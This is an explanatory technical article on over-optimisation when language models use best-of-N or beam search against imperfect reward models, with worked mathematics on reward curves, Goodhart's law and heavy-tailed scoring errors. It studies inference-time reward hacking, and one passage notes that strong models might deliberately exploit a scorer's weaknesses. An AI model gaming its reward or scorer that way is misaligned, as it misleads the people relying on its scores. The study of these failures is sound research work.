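# Over-optimisation and distribution shift when language models search harder at inference time

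## How a language model searches for an answer, and what it searches against

Inference-time search, also called test-time scaling, means having a language model produce many possible answers to a question, or many possible next steps, and using a score to choose which to keep. "Inference" means using a model after it has been trained. This search often gives better answers than a single attempt, but the result depends on the score, which only approximates what people want from an answer.

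A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one of them, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Because each draw involves chance, the same question can produce a correct solution on one run and a mistaken one on the next. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections between its units, which developers set during training.

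The reference model is the unmodified language model from which a search draws its candidate answers. It assigns a probability to every possible answer, and those probabilities are the baseline for measuring the effect of a search.

### True reward, proxy reward and the tools that supply a score

The true reward is how good an answer is by the intended standard. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give examples such as agreement with human preference, acceptance by a proof checker, and success on a suite of software tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, a correct answer to a sum has a true reward of 1 and a wrong answer has 0, while a chat reply can fall anywhere in between.

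The software usually cannot calculate the true reward at inference time, because it does not have the correct answer. A search therefore maximises a proxy reward, or score, which a computer can calculate for any candidate answer.

Choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar town involves the same substitution. The diner wants a good dinner, which is the true reward, but cannot know how good it will be before eating, so they use the average rating on a review site as a proxy reward. The rating is usually informative, but it also reflects things unrelated to the food, such as how many of the owner's friends left reviews. Sorting by rating finds the highest-rated restaurant, which may not serve the best dinner.

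For language models, the score often comes from a reward model, a trained network that assigns each answer a proxy reward. Developers commonly train reward models on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that all reward models are imperfect, partly because good human labels are scarce and partly because aims such as helpfulness or safety are hard to quantify.

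A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not only the finished answer. Training it requires a label for every step. People can write those labels, but only slowly, so many developers automate the work. They have a language model continue from a given step several times, and count the step as sound if any continuation reaches the known answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that users often read the trained reward model's score as the probability that continuing from that step will end in a correct answer.

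"Verifier" is the broadest of these terms, covering anything that accepts, rejects or scores candidates, including reward models, test suites and proof checkers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes several other kinds, among them hand-written rules and language models that write a critique before giving a verdict. Each has its own weaknesses. For example, a rule that compares text literally will reject "120 minutes" where the answer key has "2 hours".

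### Best-of-N and beam search

The simplest search is best-of-N. It has three steps:

1. Draw N answers to the same prompt from the reference model, each independently of the others.
2. Compute a score for every answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

The search budget is the number of candidates that a search may consider, which in best-of-N is N. Suppose a user asks how many days lie between 3 March and 17 May, and N is 4. The reference model produces the answers 74, 75, 76 and 75, and a reward model scores them 0.62, 0.81, 0.35 and 0.78. Best-of-4 returns the second answer, 75, which is correct and has a true reward of 1. If the reward model had given the first answer 0.90, best-of-4 would have returned 74, which has a true reward of 0, because none of the three steps uses the true reward.

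Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Doubling or squaring all four numbers in the example would therefore leave the choice unchanged.

Drawing more candidates helps because it raises the chance that at least one is good. If the reference model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, a set of 64 draws contains at least one correct solution about 96% of the time. This chance depends on coverage, which is the probability the reference model gives to good answers. Best-of-64 can therefore succeed at most 96% of the time on this problem, and it reaches that rate only if the score always ranks a correct solution above the wrong ones.

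Beam search applies the score earlier, while solutions are still unfinished. As Park and colleagues describe it, the search holds a fixed number of partial solutions, and the language model writes several possible next steps for each. A process reward model scores all the extended versions, the search keeps the best few, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. In experiments in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the search kept four partial solutions and tried 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each, so at the widest setting the process reward model ranked 48 candidates at every step. Beam search can save a lot of computation on unpromising solutions. Its particular risk, as Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, is that once the search has dropped every path to a correct solution, no later computation can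 recover it.

Hariri and colleagues distinguish both methods from a third way to use computation, letting the model work longer on one attempt. Many current systems do this by writing out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A single attempt needs no score because there are no other candidates to rank it against. Developers often combine the approaches, for instance by drawing several long attempts and choosing among them.

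### Why developers spend more computation on answers

For most of the past decade, language models improved mainly because developers trained larger networks on more data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the initial stage and from extra computation when the models are used.

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Around 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were solved only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. But on a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by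 running code.

These results, from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), show what computation can achieve under favourable conditions. The model could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs on the five main benchmarks it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right or how much credit it had earned. With that feedback, which ordinary users cannot supply, the model is in effect searching against the true reward.

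Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested the more ordinary situation, in which the system has to choose among its own candidates. They gave 100 programming problems to five lower-priced models, which makes 500 cases. One attempt per case produced 419 correct programs. The researchers then drew three programs per case and compared ways of choosing between them:

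| How the system chose its program | Correct, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, no choice | 419 |
| The same model judges three programs | 376 |
| The same, but keeping the first available program when the judge returns nothing usable | 437 |
| Keep the program that passes the most of the problem's public examples | 453 |

The last three rows use the same sets of programs, so their results differ only because of how the system chose among them. The second row's result was poor largely because the judge often failed to name any usable program, so it does not show that wrong programs misled the judge. Even so, tripling the number of candidates made the system perform worse than a single attempt until the researchers fixed the selection method.

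### How strongly best-of-N selects

The effect of best-of-N is easiest to see in terms of quantiles. An answer's quantile u is the probability that another answer drawn from the reference model for the same prompt scores lower. An answer with u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of such draws. The quantile of a single random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

With N draws, the highest quantile is below some value u only if all N draws are below u, and the probability of that is u multiplied by itself N times, or u^N. The probability density of the chosen quantile is the rate at which this grows with u:

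density of the chosen quantile = N u^(N−1)

At N = 1, the density of the chosen answer's score percentile is flat. As N grows, the density concentrates near the top. At N = 64, the chance that the chosen answer comes from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. The chosen answer almost never comes from the lower half, since all 64 draws would have to fall there.

| N | Average quantile of the chosen answer | Chance that it comes from the top 1% of scores | KL divergence, at most (nats) |
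|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 15% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 47% | 3.2 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 92% | 4.5 |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | over 99.9% | 5.9 |

Best-of-N can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw. It can return an answer only if that answer turns up among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance in a single draw. If the reference model gives a brilliant proof once in a million attempts, best-of-64 will return it at most 64 times in a million, however good the score is.

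The same limit still allows flawed answers that are less rare to become common. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's answers share a flaw, and that the reward model scores all of them above every other answer. A user who draws one answer will get the flaw on 1% of questions, while a user of best-of-64 will get it on 47%.

The limit applies to one round of selection. A search that picks the best of 12 continuations at each of ten steps can raise a solution's probability by a factor of up to 12 each time, and these factors multiply, so the figures for best-of-N do not apply to beam search.

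The last column of the table measures the overall change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each answer that the search might return has one probability under the search and another under the reference model. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the answers that the search returns. It is zero if the search changes nothing, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

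An example in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* helps explain the unit. If a system keeps drawing answers until one comes from a chosen group, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the group's original probability. Accepting only answers with the top 1% of scores gives log 100, or 4.6 nats. By the same calculation, the 3.2 nats in the table for N = 64 correspond to accepting only about the top 4%.

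For best-of-N, the formula log N − (N−1)/N is an upper bound on the divergence, although many researchers treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and showed that the true divergence can be much lower. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible answers, both equally likely. As N grows, the search almost always returns the better-scored answer, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula keeps growing. The formula is nearly exact when N is not too large and every possible answer is very improbable, which is a reasonable assumption for long written answers.

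*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for a wider family of divergences, which put progressively more weight on the answers whose probability rises most. At the extreme of that family, the bound is log N, the logarithm of the N-fold limit.

Beirami and colleagues treat a small KL divergence as desirable because it implies that the reference model's abilities largely survive the selection. A small divergence does not imply that selection improved the answers, because the bound holds for any scoring rule. For long answers, choosing by alphabetical order would move the distribution of selected answers about as far from the reference model as choosing with an excellent reward model would.

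Best-of-N and beam search do not change the language model's weights, so setting N back to 1 restores the original behaviour exactly. Reinforcement learning also optimises for a reward, but it is a training method that adjusts the weights, and the changes remain afterwards. If the true reward falls as N rises while the reference model and the score stay the same, the larger search caused the fall, because nothing else changed.

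## What over-optimisation is, and what it is not

Over-optimisation occurs when the true reward falls as the search budget grows, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues call this inference-time reward hacking. Their definition covers any search method with a setting, such as N in best-of-N, that increases both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from the reference model when it is raised. Reward hacking occurs if, above some value of the setting, the average true reward is always lower than it was at that value. They call the turning point the hacking threshold. For best-of-N, it is the peak budget, the N at which the average true reward is highest.

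Suppose that half of the reference model's answers to a question are wrong and get low scores. Another 49% are correct and score higher. The last 1% are wrong but share a flaw that earns them the highest scores. Best-of-N returns a correct answer when the N draws include at least one correct answer and none with the flaw, which happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.5^N.

| N | Average true reward | Chance of returning a flawed answer |
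|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.93 | 6% |
| 64 | 0.53 | 47% |
| 256 | 0.08 | 92% |

The peak budget here is 6, though the average score rises throughout. Up to that budget, extra draws mainly reduce the chance that a set has no correct answer. Beyond it, almost every set already has one, and extra draws mainly give the flawed answers more chances to appear.

Khalaf and colleagues list four ways in which the true reward can respond to a larger budget. It can rise throughout, or rise and then fall, as in the example. It can fall and then rise, which they call reward grokking. In that case, a developer who tested only small budgets might abandon a search that would have helped at larger ones. Finally, it can fall from the start, so that the peak budget is 1 and any search does harm. In their analysis, the pattern depends on whether higher scores go with better or worse answers among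 the lowest scores and among the highest.

They also state, as a theorem, that under best-of-N the average true reward can change direction at most once, which is too strong. In a modified version of the example, one answer in 10,000 is correct and scores above even the flawed ones, which now make up slightly less than 1%. The average true reward still peaks at 0.93 and then falls to about 0.05 at N = 450, but it rises again to 0.63 at N = 10,000. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with N. The four patterns are a complete list only if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases.

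### Disappointment

The score of a selected answer usually overstates its quality, even when selecting it was the right decision. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good, because its estimate is too high, or both. The chosen option's estimate therefore tends to be too high, even if every estimate is right on average.

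Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and a reward model scores each one either 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal probability. Across the eight combinations of errors, the top-scored answer has an average score of 0.80 and an average true reward of 0.65. The score is 0.15 too high on average, but the search still helped, because choosing at random would have given an average true reward of 0.60.

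Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. Both the spacing and the disappointment are in units of the typical error of an estimate (its standard deviation):

| Spacing between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
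| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |

The original article gave the disappointment in the middle row as only 0.22 because of an error in the simulation. With the corrected figure, someone can make the best choice almost three times out of four and still be disappointed by half a standard deviation on average.

The gap between the chosen answer's score and its true reward grows with the search budget. If every candidate has a true reward of 0.5 and the scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 3 scores averages 0.58 and the best of 64 averages 0.73. The true reward stays at 0.5, so the larger search wastes computation but doesn't make the answers worse. Khalaf and colleagues explain reward hacking by the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the prize. The curse explains why the gap widens, but a fall in quality needs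 a further cause.

Over-optimisation also differs from a plateau, where the true reward stops rising but does not fall. A plateau can happen, for instance, when a test suite accepts some wrong programs along with the right ones.

### Overthinking

Extra computation can lower accuracy even when there is no score to maximise. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the length of models' reasoning in two ways. In one set-up, they specified in the prompt how much the model should reason. In the other, they left the length to the model, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

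One task was to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, so the correct answer was always 2. The prompt included up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or irrelevant pieces of computer code, between the description and the question. With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% correct to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five of these statements and no set reasoning length, DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% correct on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and its accuracy with the irrelevant code rose when the prompt asked for more reasoning.

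In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Showing the model a few example students with their grades largely removed the problem.

The results from self-chosen lengths are hard to interpret because a model that has already made a mistake may write more as it tries to recover. The results from prompted lengths are better evidence that the extra reasoning itself did harm, since the researchers set the requested length. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to provoke the effect, which was limited to certain tasks. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, they found that accuracy stayed high with long reasoning.

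Training seems to matter too. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound, and its performance collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps, longer reasoning helped, and accuracy peaked at 76.5%. When training also penalised overthinking, the model reached 77.1% with a reasoning chain of only about 35 to 40 tokens.

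Overthinking can happen with a single attempt, so a smaller N or a better reward model would not fix it. A system that draws several long attempts and picks one can show both overthinking and over-optimisation. Developers can tell them apart by varying reasoning length at N = 1, then varying N at a fixed reasoning length.

### Goodhart's law

Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this version and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

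Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms:

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. The disappointment described above is of this form.
- Extremal: choosing extreme values of the measure leads to cases where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. An instrument that measures wind speed accurately in ordinary weather may read too low in a hurricane.
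- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so best-of-N can produce both. Causal effects need an intervention, and best-of-N only chooses among existing answers. Search can still select worse answers when the reward model favours a feature that accompanies quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, and a reward model trained on them may learn to favour length. Search then selects answers that are long for other reasons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman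 and Hilton, 2022) classes this as causal Goodhart. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, it is a worse case of the regressional and extremal forms, because nobody intervened.

Adversarial effects occur only when the model generating the answers deliberately exploits the scorer's weaknesses. Gao and colleagues judged that the GPT-3-family models in their experiments could not do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that can. The models in use today are far stronger, so we can't assume they lack this ability.

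Whether over-optimisation is regressional or extremal affects how bad the outcome can get. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected true reward always rises with the score if answer quality and the errors in the score are independent and normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when very large errors are common enough, a higher score can mean a worse answer among the top scores. Even then, as long as the errors are unrelated to quality, a better answer is at least as likely to win as a worse one, so best-of-N is no worse on average than a single draw, even if most of its advantage disappears. The search can do worse than a single draw on average, as it does in the first example of this section, only if the scorer overrates bad answers in particular.

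### Ranking solutions to grade-school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, reported a rise and fall in accuracy with real problems and known answers. They collected about 8,500 word problems at the level of grade-school arithmetic, each needing between two and eight steps, and kept 1,000 for testing. They then built their system in three stages:

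1. They trained a GPT-3 model to write solutions.
2. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer.
3. They trained a second model on these labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct.

On a test problem, the system ran best-of-N with this verifier's probability as the score. With 100 solutions per problem, a system built from models with 6 billion parameters (weights) slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

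Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the larger searches were finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They called these solutions adversarial, although nobody had designed them to get high scores. The verifier was also trained on only 100 solutions per problem, so the larger searches could find solutions rarer than most of those in its training data.

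A further result supports their suggestion. Taking a vote among the answers of several top-ranked solutions was more accurate than returning the answer of the highest-ranked one. With 100 solutions, a vote among the top three to five worked best; with 3,200, the best number was about 30. A solution with an undeserved high score can rank first on its own, but its answer is less likely to win a vote, because other solutions have to reach the same wrong answer.

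### Measuring the rise and fall with a simulated judge

Unlike grade-school problems, most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Measuring the true reward of the replies would take a great many human judgements, especially for large N. Instead of human judgements, Gao and colleagues used the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward.

The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for checking. Then they ran best-of-N with each proxy and recorded how the gold score of the chosen answers changed.

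On average, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the researchers found that this formula described the gain over a single draw:

gain = d (α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log N − (N−1)/N

The number α is the initial rate at which the gold score improves, and β determines how quickly the improvement slows and reverses. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β).

If α = 0.2 and β = 0.05 (made-up values) and the reference model has an average true reward of 0.5, the average true reward peaks at 0.7 when d = 2. This is a KL of 4 nats, which corresponds to N = 147. At N = 60,000, the average true reward has dropped to 0.63. The decline is slow because KL grows only with the logarithm of N.

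Beirami and colleagues later showed that this expression for KL is only an upper bound. That does not affect the fit, since the expression only converts N into d here. But the fitted formula cannot hold at every budget, because it predicts losses without limit, which is impossible for a reward between 0 and 1.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000. They then ran the search up to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. They also found that:

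- α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, and β was smaller for larger ones, so the decline was gentler.
- More training comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.
- A reference model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, but reached its peak at almost the same KL. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

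They repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, and the gold score again rose and then fell. The gain followed a different formula, d (α − β log d), and both the improvement and the decline took much more KL than with best-of-N, so the same KL can reflect very different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL penalty during training affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping the training early.

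Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches answers unlike those the proxy model was trained on. They argue that normally distributed errors alone could not have caused a fall. This is an interpretation of the curves, and errors that are not normally distributed could also explain them.

Later experiments with the same design support the general finding, though the rise and fall is better established than any particular equation for it. Khalaf and colleagues used a different family of models, with proxies of only 44 million parameters, and found the rise and fall in some of their runs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They propose a new formula, which accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results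 and fits better than the alternatives they tried.

### What a gold model leaves out

A simulated judge makes it possible to measure exactly how search against an imitation of a judge affects that judge's own verdicts, at budgets for which human labels would be far too expensive. It does not measure how well those verdicts match what people want. One question from the experiments by Gao and colleagues illustrates the gap: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that best-of-N returned, with scores on a scale where the reference model's average is 0:

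| N | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A description of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The riddle's answer is a sponge, which the search found at N = 10 and then discarded, but the pothole has the highest gold score in the table. The gold score can vary erratically like this on a single question, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. However many questions the researchers average over, though, a wrong answer that the gold model mistakenly scores highly still counts as a success.

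Gao and colleagues name this mismatch between the labels and what people intend as the main limitation of their work. They also note that reward models tend to resemble one another, so the results could differ with human judges. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate the same kind of bad answer, search will find such answers and the measured score will rise. The real peak budget could then be lower than the measured one. The mathematics experiment is less exposed to this problem because it used an answer key to check correctness, although it also gave full credit to right answers reached by faulty reasoning.

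## Why the very highest scores decide the outcome

Two reward models can rank answers almost equally well on average and still give very different results in a large search. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N answers, so as N grows, the result depends on a narrower range of scores at the top. A reward model that scores 98% of answers reasonably can still ruin a large search through its mistakes on the other 2%.

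The reward curve Q(u) shows where those mistakes lie. It is the average true reward of answers whose score is at quantile u among answers to the same prompt. For example, if Q(0.99) is 0.3, answers that score higher than 99% of the others have an average true reward of only 0.3.

### From the reward curve to the result of a search

Let V(N) be the average true reward of the answer that best-of-N returns. It follows from the reward curve in four steps:

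1. Pick out one of the N answers and call its quantile u. It wins if the other N − 1 answers all score lower. Each of them does so with probability u, so the chance of winning is u^(N−1).
2. Answers at quantile u have an average true reward of Q(u), so this answer contributes Q(u) u^(N−1) to the result on average.
3. The answer's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging over all the possible values gives the integral of Q(u) u^(N−1) from 0 to 1.
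4. The N answers are interchangeable, so the total is N times as large.

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

The weight N u^(N−1) is the probability density of the chosen answer's quantile, so V(N) is the average of the reward curve under that density. The derivation assumes that no two answers have the same score.

Gui and colleagues point out that this formula lets a developer estimate V(N) for many budgets from one pool of answers. For example, a developer who has collected 32 answers to each prompt and marked each one right or wrong can estimate V(N) for every budget up to 32 by averaging over all the ways of picking N answers from the 32.

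### A worked example

Suppose that Q is 0.5 for the lower half of the scores, 0.8 between quantiles 0.5 and 0.98, and 0.2 in the top 2%. The chosen answer lies in the lower half with probability 0.5^N, in the middle region with probability 0.98^N − 0.5^N, and in the top 2% with probability 1 − 0.98^N. Multiplying each probability by the true reward in that region and adding the results gives

V(N) = 0.2 + 0.6 (0.98^N) − 0.3 (0.5^N)

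The table compares this case with two others. In one, the bad region covers only the top 0.2% of scores. In the other, there is no bad region, so Q stays at 0.8 up to the highest score.

| N | Bad region: top 2% | Bad region: top 0.2% | No bad region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.649 | 0.650 |
| 4 | 0.735 | 0.776 | 0.781 |
| 16 | 0.634 | 0.781 | 0.800 |
| 64 | 0.365 | 0.728 | 0.800 |
| 256 | 0.203 | 0.559 | 0.800 |

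With the bad region in the top 2%, best-of-N performs best at N = 4, and by N = 16 it does slightly worse than a single draw. Making the bad region ten times smaller raises the best N only to 7, but best-of-N then beats a single draw up to about N = 145.

A bad region that affects 2% of scores would barely change ordinary measures of a reward model. If every answer is either right or wrong, a right answer outscores a wrong one 66% of the time without the bad region and 64% of the time with it. But the bad region cuts the average true reward of best-of-64 from 0.8 to 0.365.

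### What one more answer changes

An extra answer changes the result only if it scores higher than all the previous ones. The chosen quantile then jumps upwards, and the expected true reward changes by the difference in Q between the old quantile and the new one. The jump passes over a given quantile u if the first N answers all lie below u and the new one lies above it, which has probability u^N (1 − u). Gui and colleagues use this to write the gain from one more answer as

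V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at quantile u. If the curve consists of steps, the integral is a simple sum, in which the size of each step is multiplied by the probability of jumping over it.

The worked example has a step up of 0.3 at quantile 0.5 and a step down of 0.6 at quantile 0.98. Drawing a second answer gains 0.075 from the step up and loses 0.012 from the step down. With each further answer, the gain halves while the loss shrinks by only 2%. By the fifth answer, the loss of 0.011 exceeds the gain of 0.009, so the peak budget is 4. The loss is slightly larger on the second draw than on the fifth, but the gain outweighs it at first.

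Adding one answer to N others is most likely to move the top score from below a quantile to above it when that quantile is u = N/(N+1), which is close to 1 − 1/N. For N = 64, this quantile is 0.985, and the extra answer has a 0.6% chance of moving the top score past it. The chance of moving the top score past the median is less than one in 10^19. At large budgets, one more answer can make a difference only if Q changes near quantile 1 − 1/N, so how well the reward model ranks mediocre answers no longer matters.

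This also means that small searches can't reveal a flaw in a very thin slice of top scores. If two reward curves differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, their values of V(N) differ by less than Nδ. A flaw confined to one answer in 10,000 can therefore change the result of best-of-64 by at most 0.0064. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, for any reward curve and any largest tested budget, another curve gives almost the same results within the tested range but returns to the average of a single draw at larger budgets. Steady improvement up to N = 256 therefore doesn't guarantee good results at N = 10,000.

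### How many times the true reward can turn

Despite its name, Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", allows the true reward to rise at every budget. The formula for one more answer shows that if Q never falls, every jump leads to answers that are at least as good on average, so V(N) never falls either.

Their other claim is that V(N) changes direction at most once. This fails in the earlier example where one answer in 10,000 is correct and outscores even the flawed ones. In that example, the reward curve and V(N) both change direction twice.

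The 2025 proof wrongly treats the true reward multiplied by (1/N + log u) as a fixed function. The average of this function is the slope of V(N). The factor (1/N + log u) changes from negative to positive at quantile 0.78 when N = 4 and at quantile 0.98 when N = 64.

Gui and colleagues prove a weaker rule, that V(N) cannot change direction more often than Q does. As N grows, the search selects answers with higher rewards, which can smooth out a turn in Q but never create one. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) does the same.

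Curves with several turns are not especially unusual, because results for a whole benchmark depend on the average of the reward curves for its prompts. If easy prompts have curves that peak at a low quantile and hard prompts have curves that peak at a high one, the averaged curve can have two peaks even though each prompt's curve has only one.

Khalaf and colleagues also predict the pattern from the slope of Q at its two ends. The slope at the top end determines what happens at very large budgets. How a search begins is not determined by the bottom end, because the effect of a second answer depends on changes in Q weighted by u(1 − u), which is largest at the median and zero at both ends. In the worked example Q is flat at both ends, so their classification would place it under both steady improvement and immediate decline, although the true reward rises and then falls.

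### How errors in the score bend the curve

Much of the theory starts from a simple model in which the score equals the true reward plus an independent error, so good and bad answers are equally likely to be overrated by any given amount. Even under this assumption, the highest scores may or may not indicate a high true reward, depending on how common large errors are.

Suppose half of the answers are right, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. An answer with a score of 5 is either a right answer with an error of 4 or a wrong answer with an error of 5. If errors of 5 are much rarer than errors of 4, the answer is probably right. If they are almost as common, the answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

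The table shows the probability that an answer is right, given its score, for three distributions of the error, each with a scale of 1. The normal (Gaussian) distribution is the bell curve. In a Laplace distribution, errors become rarer by the same factor with each additional unit of size. Student's t distribution, here with 3 degrees of freedom, is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are far more common than under a bell curve.

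| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Gui and colleagues prove that these three patterns hold for any true reward with an upper and a lower limit:

- With normal errors, a higher score is always better evidence of quality. Q rises towards the highest possible true reward, so more search keeps helping. The gains become very slow, however, because extreme errors are so rare. The largest of 64 normal errors averages 2.3 standard deviations, and the largest of 1,024 averages only 3.2.
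- With Laplace errors, Q levels off between the average and the maximum. A larger search eventually wastes computation, but it does no harm.
- With heavy-tailed errors, Q eventually falls back to the average true reward of all answers. Once a search has done better than a single draw, there must be a finite peak budget, beyond which most of the benefit eventually disappears.

For heavy-tailed errors, the peak budget depends mainly on how heavy the tail is. Student's t errors have lighter tails when they have more degrees of freedom. In the example with half of the answers right, Gui and colleagues calculate a peak budget of 5 for 1 degree of freedom, 11 for 3 and between 22 and 24 for 5. Tripling the size of all the errors hardly changes these budgets and mainly reduces the search's gain at the peak.

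Whether errors are safe depends on a property called log-concavity, which roughly means that each further unit of error is at least as hard to reach as the one before. Normal and Laplace errors have this property, and under independence it guarantees that Q never falls, whatever the mix of good and bad answers. Gui and colleagues show that for any error distribution without it, Q falls somewhere for some mix of two reward levels.

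Heavy-tailed errors in a small share of answers are enough to undo the benefit of searching harder. Suppose the scoring errors are normal for 99.9% of answers and heavy-tailed for the remaining 0.1%. Almost every answer with an extreme score will come from that 0.1%, so as the search samples more answers, the true quality of the one it selects must eventually fall back to the average. If the heavy-tailed share is smaller, the same thing happens, but later.

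### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached similar conclusions for true rewards that have no upper limit. In one of their models, the system picks at random among all answers whose score exceeds a threshold. They assume the error is independent of the true reward. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected answers returns to the average over all answers if the errors are heavy-tailed enough and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail. If the errors have very light tails, the selected answers' average true reward grows without limit.

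They call the first outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The proxy reward becomes extreme, but the true reward is no higher than before the selection, though not necessarily lower.

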